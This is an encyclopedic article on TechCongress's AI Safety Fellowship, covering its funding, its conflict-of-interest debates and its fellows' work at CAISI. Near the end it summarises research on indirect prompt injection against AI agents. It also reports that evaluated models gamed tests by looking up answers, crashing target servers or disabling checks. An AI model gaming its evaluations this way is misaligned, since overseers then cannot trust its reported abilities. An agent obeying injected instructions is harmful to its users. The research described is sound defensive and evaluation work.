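# The TechCongress AI Safety Fellowship, later called the AI Security Fellowship

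## TechCongress and the federal demand for AI expertise before 2024

TechCongress is a US nonprofit that recruits computer scientists, engineers and other technologists and pays them to work as advisers in Congress for about a year. By 2024 it had been doing this for eight years, in a legislature that employed very few technologists of its own. Federal agencies had also come to need technologists. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave the agencies a long list of tasks on AI, many with deadlines of less than a year. In 2024 TechCongress opened a one-time, 12-month AI Safety Fellowship, which placed people in federal agencies rather than Congress. Its website now lists the programme as the AI Security Fellowship.

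### The shortage in Congress

Travis Moore, a former aide to Henry Waxman, a Democratic representative from California, founded TechCongress in 2015. In 2013, while Moore was working for Waxman, the House prepared to vote on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill on sharing data about cyber threats. To recommend a vote, Moore needed to know what counted as personally identifiable information and what it would mean for a company or the Department of Homeland Security to anonymise data. As Moore recalled in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), nobody on the congressional staff could help, so Moore got advice from a technology company's lobbyist.

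Moore estimated in the same testimony that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background and training in technology. The figure is a founder's best guess, offered while making the case for fellowships. Moore thought the main obstacle was getting hired, because most congressional careers start with an unpaid internship, a campaign job or a family connection, and a mid-career engineer usually has none of these. Moore saw no lack of willing people, since 865 technologists had applied to TechCongress over the previous year, some of them ready to take six-figure pay cuts. In the Politico article *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), Moore also cited Congress's 1995 closure of its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions.

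TechCongress began with little money, and in *Our Team* it credits a crowdfunding campaign in June 2015 and a grant from the Shuttleworth Foundation with keeping it going. Bordelon names Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, as its first funder. The first fellows started in early 2016. TechCongress was part of the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank, until it became independent in 2021. It now refuses corporate contributions. Its regular programme is the Congressional Innovation Fellowship. TechCongress says it had placed 123 fellows by June 2025, 30 of whom had gone on to full-time jobs as congressional staff.

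### Fellows, employees and the two branches

A fellow of this kind works in a government office but is paid by an outside sponsor. House of Representatives rules forbid the use of private money for official business, and a 1977 ethics opinion extended the ban to donated labour on the ground that it is equivalent to donated money. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) allows fellowships as an exception on the ground that they mainly educate the fellow, provided that the sponsor is independent of the office and the office does not give the fellow duties that benefit the sponsor. Members may choose which fellow they take, but they may not raise money for the programme. Someone the House does not pay is not a House employee, and the House Ethics Committee told members in a 1990 letter that such a person may not carry a business card that suggests otherwise.

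The arrangement has critics. Bordelon's article was mainly about a different programme, through which the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices in October 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied roughly 35 per cent of its funding. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said companies have a conflict of interest when they fund people who help write legislation affecting those companies. The companies replied that they had no say in choosing fellows. TechCongress could answer the charge more easily because it took no corporate money, and Moore argued that technically trained fellows make Congress better at resisting lobbyists. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute objected that fellows typically leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them, a problem that changing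 the funder does not solve. Moore partly agreed, telling Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third were able to.

Congress writes laws, sets budgets and questions officials, but the executive branch, made up of the departments and agencies under the president, carries out most federal programmes. A fellow in a senator's office might help draft a bill that tells an agency to produce standards for AI, while a fellow in the agency would help produce the standards.

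One way for an outsider to serve temporarily in a federal agency is through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Agencies can use it to borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, and nonprofits that an agency has certified as eligible, according to the Office of Personnel Management. The borrowed person either receives a temporary appointment, which makes them a federal employee while it lasts, or comes on loan. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies in both cases, according to the archived federal guidance *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*. The agency may pay all, part or none of the salary, notes the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. TechCongress did not specify in its 2024 launch announcement whether it would use this route.

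### The 2020 pilot

In the launch announcement, TechCongress compared the new programme to its Congressional Digital Service Fellowship of 2020, which it had also designed to run once and then hand over to government.

The idea for a digital service came from Congress. In March 2019 Steny Hoyer, then the House majority leader, announced that he and the Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, were committed to creating one. Their model was the US Digital Service, a team of technologists that President Obama had set up in the executive branch in 2014. A year later the pandemic sent congressional staff home, although Congress still required members to print a bill and drop it in a wooden box. TechCongress interviewed technologists in Congress and in foreign legislatures, designed a fellowship and launched it in less than six weeks, according to its report, *The Congressional Digital Service Fellowship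 Report*. Nextgov reported in *Amid Pandemic, Congressional Digital Service Fellowship Launches to Improve Legislative Branch IT* (2020) that applications opened at the end of April 2020 and closed on 10 May.

The pilot team consisted of a director, Leisel Bogan, and three fellows. The House committee on modernising Congress hosted them for about ten months. They worked with the House's support offices on electronic bill submission, systems for managing contact with constituents, rules for cloud computing and cybersecurity assessments. Moore explained the strategy during the pilot in an interview with Bannan (2021), *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*. Everyone in Congress already agreed that a digital service should exist, Moore said, and an outside organisation could take on the political risk of working out what it should look like. In early 2022 the House announced a permanent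 House Digital Service, which it funds itself.

TechCongress describes its part in this as "catalytic" on its page for *The Congressional Digital Service Fellowship*. That may well be right, though the leaders of both parties had backed the idea more than a year before the first fellow arrived. The pilot only had to show an already willing Congress how the fellowship would work, which is easier than persuading a department to create posts it has not planned for.

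### AI reaches the fellows' desks

TechCongress fellows were handling AI policy as part of their ordinary work well before the AI fellowship. Three of the organisation's announcements, *Where They're Serving* (2023), *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) and *Where They're Serving* (2024), list the portfolios of 32 fellows, and 16 of those portfolios include AI. Two members of the January 2024 class, Jason Liang and Candace Moix, later became AI Security Fellows. Liang was then working on AI for Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, and Moix was working for Senator Peter Welch of Vermont on technology matters before the commerce and judiciary committees.

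The best documented case involves Senator John Thune of South Dakota, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. Kelsey Ritchie Frierson, who had worked in start-ups and federal consulting, joined Thune's office in mid-2023 to work on AI. That November, Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act with four other senators. According to Thune's *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), the bill would have required large internet platforms to tell users when they were seeing AI-generated content. Companies deploying AI in the most critical uses would have had to assess the risks in detail and self-certify that they met Commerce Department standards.

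TechCongress lists support for this bill among its fellows' achievements. Senator John Thune's announcement mentions no fellow, but staff are seldom credited by name for such work. The fellows' placements are consistent with the claim. John Hickenlooper, another of the six sponsors, also had a TechCongress fellow working on AI at the time, and a third fellow covered AI for the Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, on which all six sponsors sat. The committee approved the bill in July 2024, according to Thune's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), but that Congress ended without enacting it.

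TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits fellows, whom it does not name, with helping to organise the Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing of 16 May 2023, at which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing an AI-generated imitation of his own voice, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" systems, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. *Our Impact* also lists Blumenthal's office among those where fellows have served, without a date. No one in the two 2023 classes went there, so a fellow from an earlier class may have done the work.

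Some of the influence came later, through fellows who stayed on after their fellowships. Joel Burke, a 2022 fellow who had worked at an AI start-up, wrote for TechCongress about helping Senator Mike Rounds's office with amendments to the annual defence bill and with the AI Insight Forums, nine meetings with outside experts that the Senate AI Working Group held for senators in autumn 2023. Burke's fellowship was with Representative August Pfluger, so his work for Rounds probably came after it.

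Moore told Bordelon in December 2023 that TechCongress avoided fellowships built around a single technology, and that it was "a red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. By the middle of 2024, TechCongress was advertising an AI fellowship. The change owed much to what the White House had by then asked of federal agencies.

### The executive order and the agencies

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It contained more than a hundred requirements and assigned a large share of the safety ones to four departments.

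Commerce had the most technical assignments under the order. It had to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had to write guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a set of slides by NIST's chief AI adviser, lists a dozen such tasks due between June 2024 and January 2025.

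The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, had 270 days to plan and begin building tools that could test whether an AI model's output posed nuclear, biological, chemical or similar dangers. Homeland Security had to assess how people might misuse AI to develop weapons of that kind, turn NIST's risk guidance into guidelines for the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, and set up an advisory board on AI safety. The State Department had to lead work with allies on a common framework for managing AI's risks and make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas.

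Testing the most advanced models was new to government, and few federal employees had done it. Many of the people with experience worked at the companies that built the models. To address the shortage, the order called for a "talent surge" and created a task force to speed up the hiring of AI specialists. Tabassi's slides show two small NIST project groups, one of twelve people and one of six, and both included students and outside associates.

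Commerce also needed staff for the US AI Safety Institute, which had not existed when Biden signed the order. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in November 2023, and the department housed it at NIST to develop voluntary safety standards. In the same slides, from June 2024, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said the institute would build the capacity to test frontier models directly, beginning with abilities that could threaten national security, and would also write guidance and do its own research. It had offices in Washington and San Francisco and could draw on a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other groups. A Senate bill of April 2024 would have written the institute into statute, as Covington's *New Bipartisan Senate Legislation Aims to Bolster U.S. AI Research and Deployment* (2024) explains. Without a statute, it rested on executive decisions,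 and in 2025 a new commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) notes.

The government also recruited through its own fellowship. In June 2024 the General Services Administration named 11 Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists from outside government who would each spend a year in an agency. It was the programme's first class devoted entirely to AI, and it fulfilled one of the order's mandates, according to Government Executive's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024). The fellows' job was mostly to help agencies use AI well. The Energy Department's fellow, for example, would work on tools to speed up permits for clean-energy projects. Of the four departments TechCongress named as possible hosts for its own fellows, Energy and State were hosts in this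 class, but Commerce and Homeland Security were not.

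## The 2024 launch: purpose, eligibility, selection and pay

TechCongress announced the AI Safety Fellowship around the beginning of June 2024. The announcement is undated, but it gives 9 July as the opening date for applications to the next congressional class. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in the dangers of advanced AI, narrows the date further. On 3 June, dschwarz (2024) wrote in *dschwarz's Quick takes* that the fellowship had opened and that applications were due on 12 June. dschwarz thought the posts were in Congress, but another member, Peter Wildeford, correctly replied that they seemed to be in the executive branch.

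TechCongress had expected the confusion and began its explanation with "I know 'congress' is in our name, but…". This was its first programme in the executive branch, and it promised not to repeat it. The fellows would be a stopgap while agencies dealt with urgent work on AI. They would also be a "proof of concept" to show agencies the value of permanent AI safety staff, much as the Digital Service pilot had done in the House.

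A fellow paid by someone else only partly tests that idea, because an agency may find an AI specialist useful and still not pay to keep one. TechCongress also did not say in the announcement how it would judge whether the concept had been proved.

The fellowship came in a summer when TechCongress had no new congressional class to train, because it had decided to recruit one larger class in January 2024 instead of the usual two smaller ones in January and June. TechCongress' *About TC* gives the "critical moment" created by the growth of AI as one of several reasons for that decision. TechCongress began discussing the change at a staff retreat in April 2023, six months before the AI executive order, so it almost certainly didn't make the change to free up time for the fellowship.

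### Aims and duties

TechCongress set four aims for the fellowship. It wanted to build the agencies' own capacity for AI safety work under the executive order, bring more public interest technologists (people who use technical skills for public purposes) into government, and give technical experts from civil society experience inside agencies. Its fourth and broadest aim was to "advance a flourishing and equitable future" by addressing AI's present risks and potential harms. TechCongress could count a fellowship as a success whether the fellow took a federal job afterwards or brought agency experience back to a nonprofit.

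Fellows were to work directly with an agency's leaders on tasks from the executive order. TechCongress gave examples of the work and did not fix a job description, since it did not yet know which agency each fellow would join. Several examples were research topics:

- Risk management is the work of identifying what could go wrong with an AI system, estimating how likely and how serious it would be, and deciding what to do about it.
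- Auditing means checking a system, or the organisation that runs it, against a set of requirements.
- Model assessments and red-teaming both examine a model's behaviour, and red-teamers do so by attacking it.

Fellows might also prepare threat assessments with experts from across government. These set out who could use AI to cause harm, how they could do it, and how much damage they could cause. Fellows might also work on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or giving useful help with a dangerous chemical. Automating these tests lets evaluators put thousands of questions to a model without a person marking every answer. TechCongress expected fellows to inform the automated evaluations that "other AI/ML engineers are building".

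That wording and most of the other duties suggest that TechCongress was recruiting advisers more than engineers. Fellows would advise agency heads and the chief AI officers whom the executive order had told agencies to appoint. They would also help draft technical guidelines, explain AI to people without technical training, and build coalitions with outside groups. TechCongress fellows already did similar work for members of Congress. An agency that needed people to write and run the tests would still have had to hire them.

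TechCongress also expected fellows to write about their experience from time to time, give presentations on it, and represent the organisation at meetings and events.

### Who could apply

The fellowship was for people in mid-career or later. TechCongress asked for seven or more years of work or postgraduate study in AI, computer science, engineering or another relevant technical field, so someone with a five-year doctorate and two years of work could qualify. It also wanted advanced technical ability, though it told applicants that successful candidates might not meet every requirement.

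TechCongress also looked for "socio-technical" expertise, meaning an understanding of how a technology interacts with the people and institutions around it. A purely technical evaluation of a hiring tool, for example, might measure how accurately it ranks candidates, while a socio-technical one would also look at how managers use the rankings and what happens to rejected candidates. The remaining requirements were good communication, an ability to deal with industry, academia, civil society and government, and comfort with ambiguity in a fast-changing field. TechCongress did not ask for experience in government.

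Applicants had to be US citizens and pass an agency background check, according to WISP's *The AI Safety Fellowship*, a version of the call posted by a network for women in security and privacy. TechCongress's congressional fellowship also accepts people eligible for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a policy that protects some immigrants who came to the country as children without legal status, but the call for AI fellows made no such exception. A citizenship rule is unsurprising for federal work, but it excluded the foreign AI experts whom the same executive order was trying to attract with easier visas.

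The WISP version also promised applicants a place in "the first AI safety tech team in government", which was an exaggeration. The US AI Safety Institute already had a director and a programme of work by June 2024, and TechCongress was offering to send fellows to as many as four departments, so they would not have formed a single team.

### Selection and matching

Names and other identifying details were removed from applications, which TechCongress said would reduce bias. An independent selection board then chose the fellows. According to the announcement, the board would look for technical expertise, commitment to the effects of technology on society, and potential for leadership in AI policy.

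TechCongress adds more criteria in the programme's FAQ, including professional achievements, potential for career growth, interpersonal skills and "tech-translation", the ability to explain technical matters to non-technical people. The board would also consider how applicants planned to use the fellowship in their careers, and whether they were committed to a diverse AI policy community that drew on several sectors. These criteria are almost word for word those of the congressional fellowship, with "AI policy" in place of "technology policy". They describe a promising future policy leader and don't address what the Energy Department or the State Department lacked.

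Successful applicants learned which department they would work for only when TechCongress made them an offer. The possible departments were Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy, and TechCongress said the placement would depend on the applicant's technical skills and work experience. Applicants could not approach several possible hosts, as congressional fellows do. This made the process faster, and departments could hardly be expected to interview a series of technologists while trying to meet the executive order's deadlines.

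TechCongress also extended its Diversity Referral Award to the programme. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* now describes the award as a $500 payment to anyone whose nominee from an underrepresented community becomes a fellow.

Fellows were due to start in August or September 2024, after passing the background check. This was a tight schedule. TechCongress now allows eight to ten weeks for its congressional fellowship's anonymous first review, two rounds of interviews and reference checks. A process of that length starting on 12 June would have ended between 7 and 21 August. For anyone to begin in August, the background check would have had to be quick or start before selection ended.

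### Pay, location and preparation

The stipend was $190,000 a year. This was nearly twice the $100,600 that TechCongress was paying its mid-career fellows in Congress at about the same time, according to TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, although the minimum experience required was similar. The most likely explanation is that AI companies were recruiting the same people. The difference is still striking, because TechCongress had always relied on technologists' willingness to take a pay cut.

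Fellows would almost certainly have to work in a federal office in Washington or San Francisco. Remote work was possible if the agency agreed, but TechCongress warned that being unwilling to work from either city could count against an applicant. San Francisco is an unusual location for a federal policy fellowship, and was probably included because the AI Safety Institute had an office there.

TechCongress said little about how it would prepare fellows for agency work. New congressional fellows have a three-week orientation on subjects such as floor procedure, committee jurisdiction and oversight letters, most of which would be of little use to someone writing test guidance at NIST. Neither the announcement nor the programme's list of duties mentions an equivalent for agency fellows. They may have had one, or may have relied on whatever introduction their departments gave new staff.

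In the announcement, TechCongress also did not promise fellows a permanent job. Its hope to "propel permanent public interest tech expertise in government" was about agencies' staffing in general.

### Funding and legal basis

At $190,000 each, stipends for the six fellows TechCongress eventually listed would come to $1.14 million for a full year. That is a large sum for an organisation that spent $2.89 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Techcongress Foundation*, although a fellowship that began in late summer would have spread its costs over two years. Revenue rose from $3.66 million in 2023 to $4.63 million in 2024, almost all of it from contributions. A new grant for the AI fellowship could explain the increase, but the filings do not divide contributions by programme.

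Records of individual grants do not show who paid for the AI fellows. The Ford Foundation gave $615,000 for the year to September 2024 to support the congressional fellowship and strengthen the organisation. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists a grant of $450,000 over three years for general support, which a nonprofit can spend as it sees fit. The Knight Foundation had put $2.5 million into expanding the congressional programme. None of the three grant records mentions AI fellows.

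The legal arrangement is also uncertain. The obvious candidate is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) names as the basis for other outside-funded AI fellowships. TechCongress told fellows that they must follow the laws and standards of conduct for federal employees, which is compatible with the Act. But this is weak evidence that TechCongress used it, because an agency could reasonably impose the same conditions on outsiders who came by another route.

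### Conflicts of interest and the dispute over outside money

Besides following the federal rules, each fellow had to sign a statement for TechCongress that they had no disqualifying conflict of interest. An interest counted as a conflict if it could significantly impair the fellow's objectivity or give any person or organisation an unfair competitive advantage. The statement covered past, present and future activities, whether paid or unpaid, as well as board memberships, consultancies and other sources of financial support. It also covered the interests of a partner or dependants. An engineer who had left an AI company but expected to return would therefore have had something to declare, even without owning any of its shares.

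TechCongress launched the programme eight months after a public argument about similar fellows. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. As Lazzaro recounts, the three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the State Department and Homeland Security, both among the departments that TechCongress would name as possible hosts. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention towards AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

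Lazzaro's description of the funder as "covertly wielding influence" is too strong for at least some of the placements, since Open Philanthropy has published biographies of its first fellows that list their previous employers. One fellow, Joseph Keller, had worked for the American Psychological Association and went to the Brookings Institution, and another had been at Nvidia. Publishing the fellows' names does not address the more serious complaint, which was about whose priorities they would bring with them.

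The main target was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that ran the fellowship. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to a similar later article, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article notes that Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, a cause that many effective altruists would favour. It does not establish that the fellow worked on the bill, and Banks's office did not respond when asked. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and lets hosts alone direct fellows' work. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and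 of effective altruism itself.

TechCongress's signed statement would have addressed only part of this criticism. It covered the fellow's interests, so it would have caught a problem like the one critics saw in Blumenthal's office, where a fellow had recently worked for a company with a stake in the legislation. But the argument over Horizon was mostly about the funder's interests, which TechCongress addresses through its rules for donors. Besides the ban on corporate money, TechCongress's *About Us* page lists two others: no funder supplies more than a quarter of the budget, and funders have no influence over who becomes a fellow, how fellows train or where they work. These are the current rules, and they may have been different in 2024.

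The ban helps less here than in the dispute over the science association's fellows, because Open Philanthropy is not a company. A foundation with firm views on AI could give to TechCongress without breaking the ban. The remaining protections would then be the limit on the foundation's share of the budget and the promise of non-interference. No public record shows who funded the AI fellowship, so outsiders cannot tell whether those protections were needed.

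TechCongress says that it has no policy beliefs and avoids candidates with narrow agendas, but this fellowship had a policy goal, reducing the harms of AI, and was tied to one president's executive order. In this respect TechCongress was more open to criticism than usual. The goal was not the one that most worried Horizon's critics, however. TechCongress's fourth aim put AI's "present risks" first, and the duties included ordinary auditing and risk management as well as the threat assessments.

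The two sides also disagree about what should happen when a fellowship ends. Many Horizon fellows received job offers from the government, and the Washington Examiner presents these offers as a way for the institute's influence to outlast the fellowship. TechCongress had set up its programme to persuade agencies to employ such people permanently.

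## The fellows, their agencies and the change of name

TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, a web page about its congressional class, lists six "AI Security fellows" at the bottom. It lists five of them with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The sixth went to the Energy Department.

| Fellow | Background | Host | Role |
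|---|---|---|---|
| Trishala Chaudhary | Aerospace engineer at Boeing; MBA from Yale | Energy Department, Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Works on AI projects across the department and its national laboratories |
| Peter Cihon | Led AI and cybersecurity policy at GitHub, a platform for sharing code | CAISI | Senior Advisor for industry partnerships and standards |
| Ben Edelman | Doctorate in computer science from Harvard; research on how AI models learn | CAISI | Agent Security Lead |
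| Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey | Doctorate in computer science from Brown; work with IBM and Adobe | CAISI | Research on measuring what AI models can do |
| Jason Liang | Product manager at Scale AI, a data company; House fellow | CAISI | Member of Technical Staff, testing models for national security risks |
| Candace Moix | Analyst at the National Security Agency and private security firms; Senate fellow | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), though listed under CAISI | Senior Advisor for AI |

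The heading of Moix's entry lists her agency as CAISI, but the biography below it places her at the Administration for Children and Families, the part of HHS that runs programmes for children and low-income families. The biography is almost certainly right, because the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, also places her at HHS. The McCain Institute's *Candace Moix* also lists the Administration among her past employers and does not mention CAISI.

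The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, received four fellows, and Energy received one. State and Homeland Security, the other two departments TechCongress had named in 2024, received none. HHS was not among the four, but TechCongress had named them only as possibilities.

The six fit the advertised requirements loosely, as TechCongress had said fellows might. Edelman and Kwegyir-Aggrey have the advanced technical training that TechCongress asked for. Cihon has a BA and a master's in technology policy, and his career has been in policy research and advocacy, so he better fits the call for "socio-technical" expertise. In *Meet the January 2024 Fellows*, Liang says he started 2024 as an ordinary Congressional Innovation Fellow, while Moix has the "Senior" title of the mid-career track. Liang therefore moved within a year from the early-career track to a programme for people in mid-career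 or later.

TechCongress had also wanted to give civil society experts time in an agency, but none of the six biographies shows a fellow coming straight from a nonprofit job. Kwegyir-Aggrey had contributed to projects with the American Civil Liberties Union, and Cihon had been a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford.

### Late starts and longer stays

TechCongress had planned for the fellows to start in August or September 2024, but its list now dates them to January 2025. At least two of them probably started between those dates. NIST's staff pages *Benjamin Edelman* (2024) and *Jason Liang* (2024) date from 5 and 21 November 2024 respectively. An employer may create a staff page shortly before a person's first day or some time after it, so these starting dates are approximate. Liang also had to finish his House fellowship. TechCongress may have dated the AI fellows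 to January 2025 because it was listing them with that month's congressional class.

The fellows arrived at an awkward time. On 20 January 2025, President Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI executive order, whose tasks TechCongress had recruited the fellows to carry out. The same day, the Office of Personnel Management suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, many of them recent hires, who are easier to dismiss than other federal staff. FAI's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the danger this posed to the institute. By mid-February, the press was reporting plans to dismiss about 500 such employees at NIST, the institute's parent agency, according to *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), a statement by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that opposed the cuts.

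No source reports that a fellow lost their post. TechCongress describes its four fellows at the institute as working for CAISI, a name the institute has had only since June 2025, so they probably kept their posts. If TechCongress was still paying their stipends, NIST would have saved little money by ending their placements.

A twelve-month fellowship that began in November 2024 would have ended in November 2025, but Edelman and Liang both appear to have stayed longer. NIST updated Edelman's page on 2 December 2025 and still gave his title as Agent Security Lead. It updated Liang's page in January 2026, and in July 2026 his page at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank where he is also a fellow, still described him as a member of CAISI's technical staff. Cihon was a Senior Advisor at CAISI in January 2026, but his starting date is not public, so he may still have been in the original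 year of his fellowship.

Edelman and Liang are probably federal employees, since their NIST staff pages label both names "(Fed)". The types of staff listed in a NIST directory include "Fed", "Assoc" and "Ctr", which seem to stand for federal employees, associates and contractors. The two are not necessarily permanent employees, and could, for instance, hold temporary appointments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. NIST may also have changed the labels when it updated the pages, about a year after creating them.

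Kwegyir-Aggrey's fellowship had ended by mid-January 2026, when TechCongress' *Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey* described it in the past tense. His name is on two CAISI publications from the following weeks, but reports often appear after an author has left. In January, TechCongress' *Trishala Chaudhary* still described her as serving at the Energy Department. Moix has left HHS and is co-founder and chief executive of MyCapitol, a nonprofit that maps the networks of influence behind legislation.

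The longer stays at CAISI are encouraging but not very strong evidence that the fellowship worked as a proof of concept, because the institute existed to test AI models and hardly needed persuading to employ people who could do so. HHS was a harder case, and there is no public evidence that it replaced Moix with a permanent specialist.

### Testing models and securing agents

Cihon, Chaudhary and Moix took advisory posts of roughly the kind TechCongress had advertised, but the other three did more technical work.

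Liang works with other agencies and the companies that build the most advanced models to test AI systems for national security risks. This is part of CAISI's work, which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes. CAISI runs automated tests of general abilities such as mathematics and software engineering, and of "dual-use" abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It also quickly evaluates new Chinese models. Liang previously worked with the Pentagon's chief AI office and its Defense Innovation Unit while at Scale AI, according to TechCongress' *Jason Liang*. Neither of his biographies names a model he has tested, so he cannot be credited with any particular evaluation.

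Edelman works on the security of AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or sending an email. According to TechCongress' *Ben Edelman*, his team tracks how vulnerable AI systems are to deliberate attacks and works on making them more secure. In one common attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads during a task, and the agent follows them as if they had come from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose 31 authors include Edelman, found that all 13 models tested were vulnerable to this attack.

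Cihon and Edelman worked on the same subject from the policy side. In January 2026 CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked companies, researchers and the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, and gave Cihon as the contact. Both fellows then helped write *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new kinds of threat and that security worries are holding back their use. Respondents thought that established cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to publish practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards, the area Cihon works on at CAISI.

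Edelman also worked on the problem that an agent can sometimes pass a test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. CAISI built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for such cases, and Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes two kinds. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer, for example by looking up a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In "grader gaming", the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended. For example, some models that were asked to exploit a particular flaw in a server instead flooded it with traffic until it crashed.

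On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, models succeeded by crashing the server in this way in at least 4.8 per cent of transcripts. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they succeeded by finding answers online in at least 0.3 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, they succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1 per cent and by disabling checks in at least 0.2 per cent. These are minimum figures because the search may have missed some cases. Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to review transcripts, close loopholes in the tasks and tell models clearly what they may and may not do.

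Kwegyir-Aggrey worked on another weakness of AI tests, the uncertainty in their scores. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and those questions are a random sample of all the similar questions that someone might have asked, its accuracy on the whole set could easily be several points above or below 80 per cent. A second model that scored 83 per cent might therefore be no better. The usual formula for the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), gives 4 percentage points, and so a 95 per cent range of roughly 72 to 88 per cent for the first model.

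Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. They estimate the second with generalized linear mixed models, which can separate differences between AI models from differences in question difficulty. They tried the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models across three popular benchmarks. It estimated generalized accuracy correctly and measured the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression. It also showed which questions were hardest, which can help evaluators find flaws in a benchmark. NIST also lists Kwegyir-Aggrey as a co-author of a March 2026 report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems in use.

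Less is public about the fellows' work outside CAISI. At HHS, Moix led efforts to understand and manage the risks of AI in federal programmes, according to the AI Now Institute. This was probably the placement closest to TechCongress's stated aim of addressing AI's present risks. TechCongress describes Chaudhary's job at Energy mainly as speeding up AI innovation to make the United States more competitive, and says her portfolio covers national security, scientific discovery and energy. No source connects her with the testing tools that Biden's order had required of her department.

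### From "safety" to "security"

TechCongress recruited all six people for an AI Safety Fellowship. It later renamed the programme the AI Security Fellowship, and a comparison of two versions of its programme page suggests that it changed little else.

In the older version, fellows would help with "AI Safety initiatives" in the federal government and build agencies' capacity to "advance AI safety". TechCongress changed these phrases to "AI Security initiatives" and "advance AI security" in the newer version. The eight examples of duties and the eligibility requirements are the same. TechCongress kept the planned start of August or September 2024, which had long passed. It also kept the list of four possible departments, although a fellow had gone to a fifth, and still gave Biden's 2023 order as the source of the agencies' responsibilities, although Trump had revoked it.

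The newer version still mentions "AI safety" twice. One duty is to help develop "technical guidelines and best practices for AI safety", and the programme is still called the AI Safety Fellowship in the section on conflicts of interest. These look like oversights. An organisation redefining the programme would probably have revised the duties and removed the revoked order.

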